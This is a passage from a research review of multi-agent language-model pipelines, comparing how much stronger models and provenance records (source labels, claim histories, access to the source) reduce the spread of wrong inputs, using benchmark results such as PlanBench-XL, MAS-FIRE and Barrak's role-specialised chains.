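| Wrong number or ranking | AutoGen | 100% → 53% | 100% → 82% |
| Wrong label or meaning | LangGraph | 100% → 79% | 100% → 96% |
| Wrong label or meaning | smolagents | 100% → 46% | 100% → 71% |
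| Wrong label or meaning | AutoGen | 100% → 71% | 83% → 88% |

On the numerical questions, the two models were equally accurate with unaltered results. With altered results, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 78%, so the stronger model lost far less accuracy.

Some of the gap could arise because the models called different tools and so received different numbers of altered results. But among the runs that received one, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the wrong answer without any check or warning in 52% to 79% of numerical cases, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 17% to 26%. The conditions also made errors easier to catch, because the numerical tables had at most 12 rows and the tool returned the correct result the second time. In tests with GPT, Tao and Yin found that agents sometimes checked and still gave the wrong answer, especially when later results could be wrong too.

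### Failing tools and longer routes

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, tests how agents cope when they have to find another way to the answer. It gave ten models 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools, which the agent can't see in full and has to search as it goes. Every task needs at least five tool calls, and each call supplies information for a later one.

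The researchers then replaced some of the necessary tools with faulty ones but always left at least one working route. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks normally, about 30% in the standard version with a single working route, and 11.36% in the worst condition, where only the longest route still worked. A large part of the drop to 11.36% therefore came from the length of the remaining route, and only some of it from bad values.

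Contamination is easier to see in the records of individual calls. Some faulty tools returned an error, and others returned a wrong value, sometimes as odd as "tuna" for the status of a refund. When a tool returned a wrong value, GPT-5.4 used it in a later call 55.9% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 75.5% of the time. The average across the four models in this analysis was 42.2%. No model reused an error message as a value.

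Models also differed in how they failed. When GPT-5.4 failed with faulty tools present, it said it could not give the answer in 80.6% of the cases analyzed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead gave a wrong value in 65.9% of its failures, and Llama did so in 71.7%. The benchmark counts both outcomes as failures, but in a chain, only a stated failure would give the next stage something explicit to respond to.

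When the software prompted agents that were about to give a wrong answer to keep exploring, most models gained less than 5 points, which did little to close the gap. The researchers ran the faulty-tool tests on four models but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved the most tasks (77.1%) under normal conditions. Each test involved a single agent with tools, so the results apply only indirectly to handoffs between agents.

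### When obedience does harm

The fourth effect of capability is the hardest to isolate, because following instructions is normally an advantage. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a case where it was a serious disadvantage. They injected 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems, running them first with GPT-5 and then with the weaker DeepSeek-V3.

One of the systems, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables. A generator proposes an answer, a judge checks it, and if the judge finds an error, a refiner corrects it. In the "blind trust" test, the researchers told the judge to trust the generator without checking, and then put errors into the generator's reasoning. The table gives the results for this fault and three others, as a share of the tasks that each model solved without a fault:

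| System | Fault | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-Critic | Judge told to trust the generator | 6.3% | 70.6% |
| Table-Critic | An agent has two conflicting roles | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| MetaGPT (writes software) | False information in a message | 45.3% | 23.3% |
| MetaGPT | A plan that can't work | 55.9% | 43.8% |

GPT-5 followed the instruction and passed the errors on, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. The paper reports that GPT-5's judge accepted the wrong reasoning in 93.68% of its failed cases, but this equals the share of all tasks that failed (100% minus the 6.32% that succeeded), so it may not be a separate measurement.

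This doesn't make DeepSeek-V3 better at detecting errors in general. A judge that ignores a bad instruction may also ignore a good one, and the researchers call its recovery accidental. The two models come from different developers and differ in more than capability. The result is still relevant to accidental errors because a builder might give a similar instruction for ordinary reasons. For example, to save time, a company could tell its payment agent to treat the discount agent's figure as final. An agent that follows instructions more closely would then be less likely to question $2,160.

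GPT-5 did better in MetaGPT, a chain in which agents can look up earlier messages in a shared pool. According to Jia and colleagues, GPT-5 compared the false information with the original task specification and often restored the right version. In Camel, a third system without such a pool, the stronger model had little advantage. In the data-table experiment, too, the better model gained most when it could go back to the source.

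### Day-long software tasks

The best reason to expect greater capability to help more is the record of recent agents, which by late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this kind of progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes 50% of the time. In 2025, it found that the time horizon of frontier models was doubling about every seven months.

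Such tasks would be almost impossible if agents made errors at the rates in many of the experiments above and never repaired them. To complete 500 dependent steps half the time without repairing errors, an agent can err on no more than about one step in 720. Recent agents must either make very few errors or repair many of them. The time horizon measures success on whole tasks, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

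Errors are unusually easy to repair in software work. The agent can reread the code and run it, and a failed test is an explicit error, which agents notice far more reliably than a wrong value. Test results also come from the program rather than from an upstream message, so a later step can find evidence of an early error without relying on earlier summaries.

But a test is unlikely to catch an error if it relies on the same wrong information as the program. Suppose an agent misreads the discount as 20% and writes the software for the supplier payments. If it also writes the tests, they will probably check for 20%, and the wrong program will pass. A test that someone else derived from the contract would reveal the mistake.

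Agents also overlook evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs, most of them from two multi-agent systems. In one of those systems, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error that the agents never used. The failure typically became visible 8.5 steps after an agent misread information and 5 steps after an agent invented a fact. Because all of these runs failed, the figures can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

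Feedback can make a weak agent worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. It cites earlier work in which a second attempt went wrong more often when the failed first attempt was still in the context. This resembles self-conditioning and suggests that a retry should start from a clean context.

An experimenter could measure how much tests help by giving the same agents the same long tasks with and without permission to run tests. If success rates fell sharply without tests, much of the recent progress would depend on outside evidence. If they barely changed, low error rates would better explain the progress.

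As of early December 2026, no known test had given wrong inputs to the models released that autumn. The game-world experiment included GPT-6 Astra, but the notes in that experiment had lost information, and the researcher did not plant errors in them. The contamination results in this section therefore come from models up to the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models may recover more often when they can see the source.

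### Changing only the later stages

A builder can test whether stronger models make up for bad inputs by keeping a weak first stage and upgrading the stages after it. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) includes this comparison, although Barrak did not present it that way. The study ran chains of three agents on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's output, and a critic reviews the result. Every stage sees the question, so these are re-grounded chains.

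Two of the chains started with GPT-4o as the planner. In one, GPT-4o also filled the later roles. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 was the executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three models, was the critic. These are the error rates:

| Questions | GPT-4o planner | Final answer, GPT-4o in both later stages | Final answer, Claude and then Gemini | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (school and admission exams) | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
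| LogiQA (logic) | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
| PythonIO (programming) | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The stronger later stages removed about three quarters of the planner's errors on AGIEval, nearly all on PythonIO and a third on LogiQA. When GPT-4o reviewed its own work, the error rate fell only on AGIEval. A stronger model can therefore make up for bad inputs in chains like these.

As the last column shows, Gemini could answer most of the questions without help, which suggests that it replaced wrong answers with its own. The chain never did better than a single call to Gemini, and it did slightly worse on two of the three sets, perhaps because wrong messages overrode some of Gemini's correct answers. In a strict chain, the later stages do not receive the question, so upgrading them could not have produced this result. This is why the newest models still lost a lot of accuracy in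 the strict mathematics chains.

Some of Barrak's other figures may be unreliable. Claude answered only 53.5% of the PythonIO questions correctly on its own but 96% as a planner, even though it saw only the question in both cases. The prompt or the software that read its answers probably caused the gap. Gemini's two sets of scores agree closely, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison in the table.

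A strong model may also find a weaker model's errors easier to fix than its own. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a 2026 study of older models, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. After three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its own errors, while DeepSeek stopped improving at 20%. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that self-correction could then get worse as models improve. But the two models were correcting different mistakes, and DeepSeek's were probably on harder questions, so GPT-3.5 isn't necessarily better at correcting errors.

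### Where to put the strongest model

Barrak concludes that the planner matters most, and the planners' error rates did differ widely. On AGIEval, they were 7.4% for Gemini, 13.4% for Claude and 40.5% for GPT-4o. But these rates alone can't show where a strong model is most useful, because later stages may repair the planner's mistakes. The rule for assigning blame also favours Barrak's conclusion. If the first answer is wrong and no later stage fixes it, the planner usually gets the blame, even if none of the models could have solved the question.

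A better test compares the same three models in opposite orders. Barrak did this with two kinds of handoff, a simple one that passed on the current answer and a structured one with a fixed format and checks. The table shows final accuracy:

| Questions | Handoff | Gemini first, GPT-4o last | GPT-4o first, Gemini last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | Structured | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| LogiQA | Structured | 83.8% | 80.6% |
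| PythonIO | Structured | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| AGIEval | Simple | 87.1% | 81.4% |
| LogiQA | Simple | 81.3% | 79.6% |
| PythonIO | Simple | 71.7% | 99.2% |

With structured handoffs, putting the strongest model first produced four more correct answers out of 263 on AGIEval, nine more out of 283 on LogiQA and no more on PythonIO. These differences are small enough to be chance. With simple handoffs, the order mattered much more on PythonIO, where the chain did better with the strongest model last. When GPT-4o was last, it apparently replaced many of Gemini's correct answers with wrong ones, and the chain did little better than GPT-4o alone, at 69.3%.

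Barrak also recommends a role for each model based on how often it repaired errors. As an executor, Claude made repairs in 10% of cases and Gemini in 1.3%, so Barrak calls Gemini a weak corrector. But Gemini worked as executor only after Claude or another Gemini, while Claude sometimes followed GPT-4o and had many more mistakes to fix.

The best place for the strongest model depends on which stages have access to the source. In a strict chain, where only the first stage reads the source, the strongest model should go first, because later stages cannot recover what the first one gets wrong. If every stage has access to the source, a strong final model can correct earlier mistakes, but a weak one can change right answers to wrong ones. In that case, a builder who can afford only one strong model should try it both first and last, and measure how often the final stage introduces such errors.

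## Does recording where an input came from make a chain more reliable?

Builders use the word provenance for three different things: a label that names a claim's source, a record of the steps that produced the claim, and access to the source itself. In the contract example, each would help the payment agent differently when it receives the wrong figure, $2,160:

| What comes with the $2,160 | Example | What the payment agent can do |
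|---|---|---|
| A label | "Source: supplier contract" | Decide how far to trust the figure |
| A record | "Reader copied $2,400 from page one; discount agent subtracted 10%; nobody checked the total" | Redo the subtraction and see that the total is unchecked |
| Access | The contract | Find the $4,200 and pay $3,780 |

A label naming the contract as the source could do harm here, because it makes the figure look trustworthy. A record of the calculation lets the agent confirm that 10% off $2,400 is $2,160, which may make it more confident in a wrong number. But the record also shows that nobody checked the total, so the agent can ask a person to look. The agent can correct the payment only if it has access to the contract. If the company has thousands of contracts, the agent also needs the label or the record to know which one to open.

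A record of what happened also doesn't by itself show that a claim is right. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. An accurate record of the contract chain would trace the payment back to $2,400, although nothing in the contract supports that number. The survey found no benchmark that tests the complete path from a source to a final answer, so the evidence comes from experiments on separate parts of that path.

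### What a label can do on its own

Labels alone have a weak effect. Gong and colleagues found that calling a message "unverified" did not stop it from overriding correct answers. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a notice that a different model had done the earlier steps did not remove the loss when a stronger Claude model took over from a weaker one.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, measured the effect of a label more precisely. They gave five open models 450 tasks in which the model had to choose an action and its details, such as how many bags to book for an airline passenger. Each prompt contained the information needed for the right choice. The researchers added a statement that pointed to a wrong choice and labelled it as coming from either a trusted or an untrusted source. Some prompts also included a rule about which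 kinds of source may determine the action.

| | Wrong statement marked trusted | Wrong statement marked untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the rule | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Errors with the rule | 12.2% | 9.5% |

Marking the statement as untrusted lowered the error rate by 2.7 percentage points with the rule, but by only 1 point without it. The models made errors in 6.7% of cases without the statement, so even with the rule, the label removed only about half of the errors the statement had added.

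Larger models did not consistently benefit more from the rule. When the statement was marked untrusted, the rule cut the error rate of Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) from 20.8% to 2.7%. Llama 3.3 70B improved less, from 13.7% to 7.4%, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not improve. Liao and colleagues built the tasks to contain conflicting information, so these error rates are not estimates of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

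### Sending a record with every claim

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested a fuller record in chains of five agents. They started with claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each agent had to write a concise, verified summary for the next one, although it had no new evidence to check the claims against.

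In the text-only version, each agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the other version, each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return all of these in a structured format (JSON). The researchers ran both versions with a single model at every stage and with five different models in a fixed order, which made four conditions. All five models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

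After each stage, software checked whether the agent had preserved the record. The output passed if the agent had:

1. returned valid JSON that contained a claim;
2. reported the support status it had received;
3. named the same source;
4. kept the evidence it had received;
5. given a history and a count of handoffs that matched its place in the chain.

A separate language model compared the meaning of each output with the original claim. These are the results after the fifth agent:

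| | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Unsupported additions, as a share of the text | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |
| Passed all five record checks | – | 91.5% | – | 99.9% |

Claims were distorted much less with the record. In the text-only chain of five models, the share of claims that kept their original meaning fell from 79% to 42% at the fourth agent, Mistral 7B. With the record, the share fell by only 4 percentage points at the same agent.

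But keeping a claim unchanged doesn't make it true. All these claims were unsupported at the start, and the chains with a record delivered at least 95% of them to the end unchanged. In the contract example, such a record would help the reader's $2,400 reach the last agent unchanged. Its practical benefit is that the last agent would also receive the status "unsupported", if every agent had kept it. The five checks compare each record only with the one the agent received, so they can't detect a status that was wrong from the start.

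It is also unclear which part of the record helped, because Cao and Dou did not test the parts separately. In the single-model chains, 98.1% of the claims kept their meaning after the first agent when the record was used, compared with 74.7% without it. That gap is already two thirds of the final advantage, even though there was almost no transmission history to use at that point. The format may explain much of the gain, because an agent that has to fill in a field for the claim will probably copy it, while an agent that writes a summary will rephrase it. A useful control would be to use the same JSON format without source information.

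The agents also damaged the records. In the single-model chains, 6% to 16% of outputs at each stage failed at least one check, and 35% of Mistral 7B's outputs did in the mixed chain. A builder can avoid this damage by having ordinary software carry the record alongside the message, so no model has to copy it.

### When two reports share one source

A record can also show that two messages are less independent than they look. Suppose the discount agent and a budget agent both tell the payment agent that the contract total is $2,400. If both copied the number from the reader, their agreement doesn't confirm it, because only one agent has read the contract.

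Medical research has the same problem, because a single clinical trial can produce several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models count such papers as separate studies. They gave a model a medical claim and evidence from one trial, then added either a later paper on that trial or a paper on a different trial.

When asked directly which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten runs for each of three claims. When asked in separate runs to weigh the evidence, it counted the later paper on the same trial as independent confirmation in all five runs for each claim. It handled exact repeats and empty updates correctly in all 45 runs, so it failed only when the same trial appeared in a different paper. Because the two tasks ran separately, the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.5 considered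 the shared trial while weighing the evidence.

For one claim, about a treatment for kidney disease, the researchers then supplied the missing step by telling the model either how the added paper was related to the earlier evidence or, more generally, how to treat papers that share a study. With either kind of help, GPT-5.5 no longer made the error in any of five runs, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, made the error in all five runs with each kind of help.

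An instruction to combine evidence by trial gave similar results on two further claims. On both, GPT-5.5's errors fell from four of five runs to none. Ministral 3 8B's errors fell from five to none on the one claim that allows a comparison, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B still made the error every time. These are very few claims, and repeated runs of one prompt show only that a model's answer is stable. Still, the same information about a source corrected some models and had no effect on others.

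*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) studies grouping more directly by keeping the content of the records fixed and changing only the keys that mark which ones share a source. Changing the keys changes how much weight the models give the evidence.

### Naming the file to trust

An agent with access to the right source may still not open it. Many systems save a tool's long output to a file to keep it from filling the context window, and leave the agent to open the file when needed. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions about its results.

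The simulator writes a report with each value rounded to the precision of the answer options. An agent can also design and request a second file, which gives the same values with more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the file GPT-5.1 had designed gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only that file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

When agents received a table of contents instead of the full report, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 didn't open the report in 42% to 60% of runs. The researchers reran all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and found that the agents had computed the right value about as often as with the full report, but gave it as their answer less often. In another test, GPT-5.2 continued from an identical finished simulation with either the full report or the table of contents. It answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the full report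 and 61.8% with the table of contents.

The researchers then tried two instructions. One explained how to round. The other named the report as the authoritative source, explained that its values had the right precision, and told the agent not to answer from its own files. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the agent received | Runs in which it saw none of the report | Right answer after seeing the right value | Questions answered correctly |
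|---|---|---|---|
| The full report | 0% | 95% | 67.7% |
| A table of contents | 57% | 84% | 63.3% |
| A table of contents and the rounding rule | 55% | 82% | 59.5% |
| A table of contents and the name of the file to trust | 0% | 99% | 66.8% |

Naming the file brought GPT-5.2 back to about the accuracy it had with the full report. It scored only 3.5 points higher than with the table of contents alone in this comparison, but three earlier runs with the table of contents had averaged 58.0%. The change in behaviour is clearer, because the agent now read the report every time and almost always used the value in it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each gained about 8 points.

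Gong and colleagues, by contrast, found that a note saying the evidence takes precedence barely reduced overrides. The results probably differ because their receivers already had the evidence in the prompt and followed the message anyway, while the simulator agents had often not opened the report until the instruction got them to. Telling an agent where to look may therefore help much more when it has missed the source than when it has read both versions and chosen the wrong one.

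The results also depended on the model. Without any special instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the report unopened in only about one run in ten. When it saw a value that had to be rounded, it chose the cut-off version in 1 of 35 cases, compared with 26 of 35 for GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues did not determine which property of the models causes this difference.

### Systems that act on the record

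A chain can also use provenance without relying on the agents to respond to it. *From Spark to Fire* describes a software layer between the agents that keeps a history of every claim. The layer splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.

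All other claims count as uncertain. On the strictest setting, the layer checks every uncertain claim against outside evidence. On the middle setting, it checks only those from influential agents, and on the lightest, it lets all uncertain claims through with a warning tag. The layer limits the number of rewrites so two agents can't get stuck in a loop.

The researchers planted a false claim in each run and recorded whether it reached the final result. They then removed parts of the layer one at a time:

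| Version | Runs with no false claim in the result | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 2.2% | 7,365 |
| No blocking or rollback | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No detection | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Whole messages instead of single claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |

In the main tests, the complete layer on its strictest setting kept 94% of results free of the false claim. Detecting suspicious claims without blocking them barely helped, and it used nearly five times as many tokens as having no layer. The agents evidently kept using claims that the software had flagged as suspicious, much as the models in the label experiment used statements marked as untrusted.

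The setting that used the fewest tokens needed about 21,200 for each usable result without the false claim, and it kept 89% of results free of the claim. The strictest setting raised that share by 5 percentage points but needed about 57,600 tokens per usable result without the claim, about 2.7 times as many. Guards can also block too much. Two others in the comparison kept 76% and 79% of results free of the false claim, but only 16% and 11% of their runs produced a result that was both usable and free of it.

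The layer's main weakness is that it relies on what it has already confirmed. For outside evidence, it used a knowledge base that the researchers had built, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. If such a layer confirmed the $2,400 by mistake, it would approve the $2,160 that follows from it. It could also block a later agent that had read the contract correctly, because $4,200 would contradict a confirmed claim.

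Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested checks at the boundaries between agents. The paper is about settings and other information that persist unnoticed in the software around a model. For example, one agent sets a shared tool to write dates with the year first. Another agent later uses the tool expecting the month first, so its analysis goes wrong even though every tool call succeeded.

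In a chain with a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator, the share of contaminated outputs rose from 40% to 75% over the four stages, so the final validator evidently did not stop the spread. An external check at each boundary between stages blocked all the contamination, but it needed correct reference outputs from before the contamination began. Like the results for the gates with reference values described earlier, this is the best result a check could achieve.

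Wang also tried a check that needs no references, in which a separate model call with a clean context reviews the output. In tests of eight models outside the chain, it reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. When the model reviewed its own output in the contaminated context, the results ranged from a 45% reduction to a 14% increase. A clean context helps, but much less than a correct reference.

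Some boundary checks can use a company's own rules as their reference. *Maat* (2026) gives pricing and tax rules as examples, and its tests include an invented discount that leads to a wrong invoice. Such a check could confirm that the discount agent subtracted 10%, but it would need the contract to detect that the total is wrong.

### Does provenance matter more than capability?

In its weak form, the claim that provenance matters more than capability means that a more capable model cannot replace a missing source. In its strong form, it means that capability hardly matters once agents know where their inputs came from and can check them.

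The best argument for the weak form is the information limit described earlier. If a fact is lost from the message, the receiver can recover it only by inferring it from something else. Liu's game worlds show this limit with recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. None of the six models scored more than 2.21 out of 5 without any information from earlier lives, but all of them scored at least 4.61 when given the designer's complete note on the rules.

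The main objection is that a source is seldom missing this completely, because a model, especially a stronger one, can use background knowledge to fill in or question some values. The weak form therefore holds only for facts that a model can't reconstruct, such as the total of a particular contract and many of the names, dates and amounts that agents pass to each other.

Liu's scores are also the best evidence for the strong form. With the complete note, the six models scored within 0.4 points of each other, and the note raised each model's score by at least 2.4 points. But a model that has all the rules has little left to work out, so a harder task might reveal differences that these games don't. In the simulator experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered 81.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 61.7%, although both were given the name of the file to trust.

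The first of two further objections to the strong form is that a record can faithfully preserve a false claim. Some agent has to read the source correctly, and a better model makes fewer mistakes. Gong and colleagues tried four upstream models, which were right between 37% and 85% of the time. The more accurate models caused fewer overrides, although none eliminated them. A better reader might also have prevented the $2,400, which a perfect record of the reader's work would not have done.

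The other objection is that a model has to be capable enough to use the record. GPT-5.5 corrected its count of the medical trials when told about the shared source, but Qwen3-4B did not. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) gave six models the same structured account of another agent's unfinished work. All six were better at finding the relevant evidence in a code repository with this account than with a transcript of the agent's most recent steps. On other tasks, the benefit depended on the model. Gemini gained nearly 11 points on tasks that involved continuing work on files. Kimi gained 6 points on tasks that depended on an earlier conversation, but lost 9 on tasks that depended on the state of tools.

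These objections are enough to reject the strong form of the claim. The evidence against it covers models of very different capability, in chains and tasks where the agents had the source or a good record.

The more modest claim that provenance usually matters more than capability is hard to test because the answer depends on the size of each change. Giving the payment agent the contract improves provenance much more than adding a label does. Similarly, replacing a model with its successor may improve capability much less than replacing a 4-billion-parameter model with a frontier model. To rank provenance and capability in general, we would need some way to compare the sizes of these changes.

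For a particular chain, though, a builder can measure both effects directly by testing a weak and a strong payment agent, each with and without the contract, on the same wrong messages. The weak form predicts that both agents will fail without the contract, and the strong form predicts that they will do about equally well with it. None of the experiments described here makes this full comparison while changing only a later stage of the chain.
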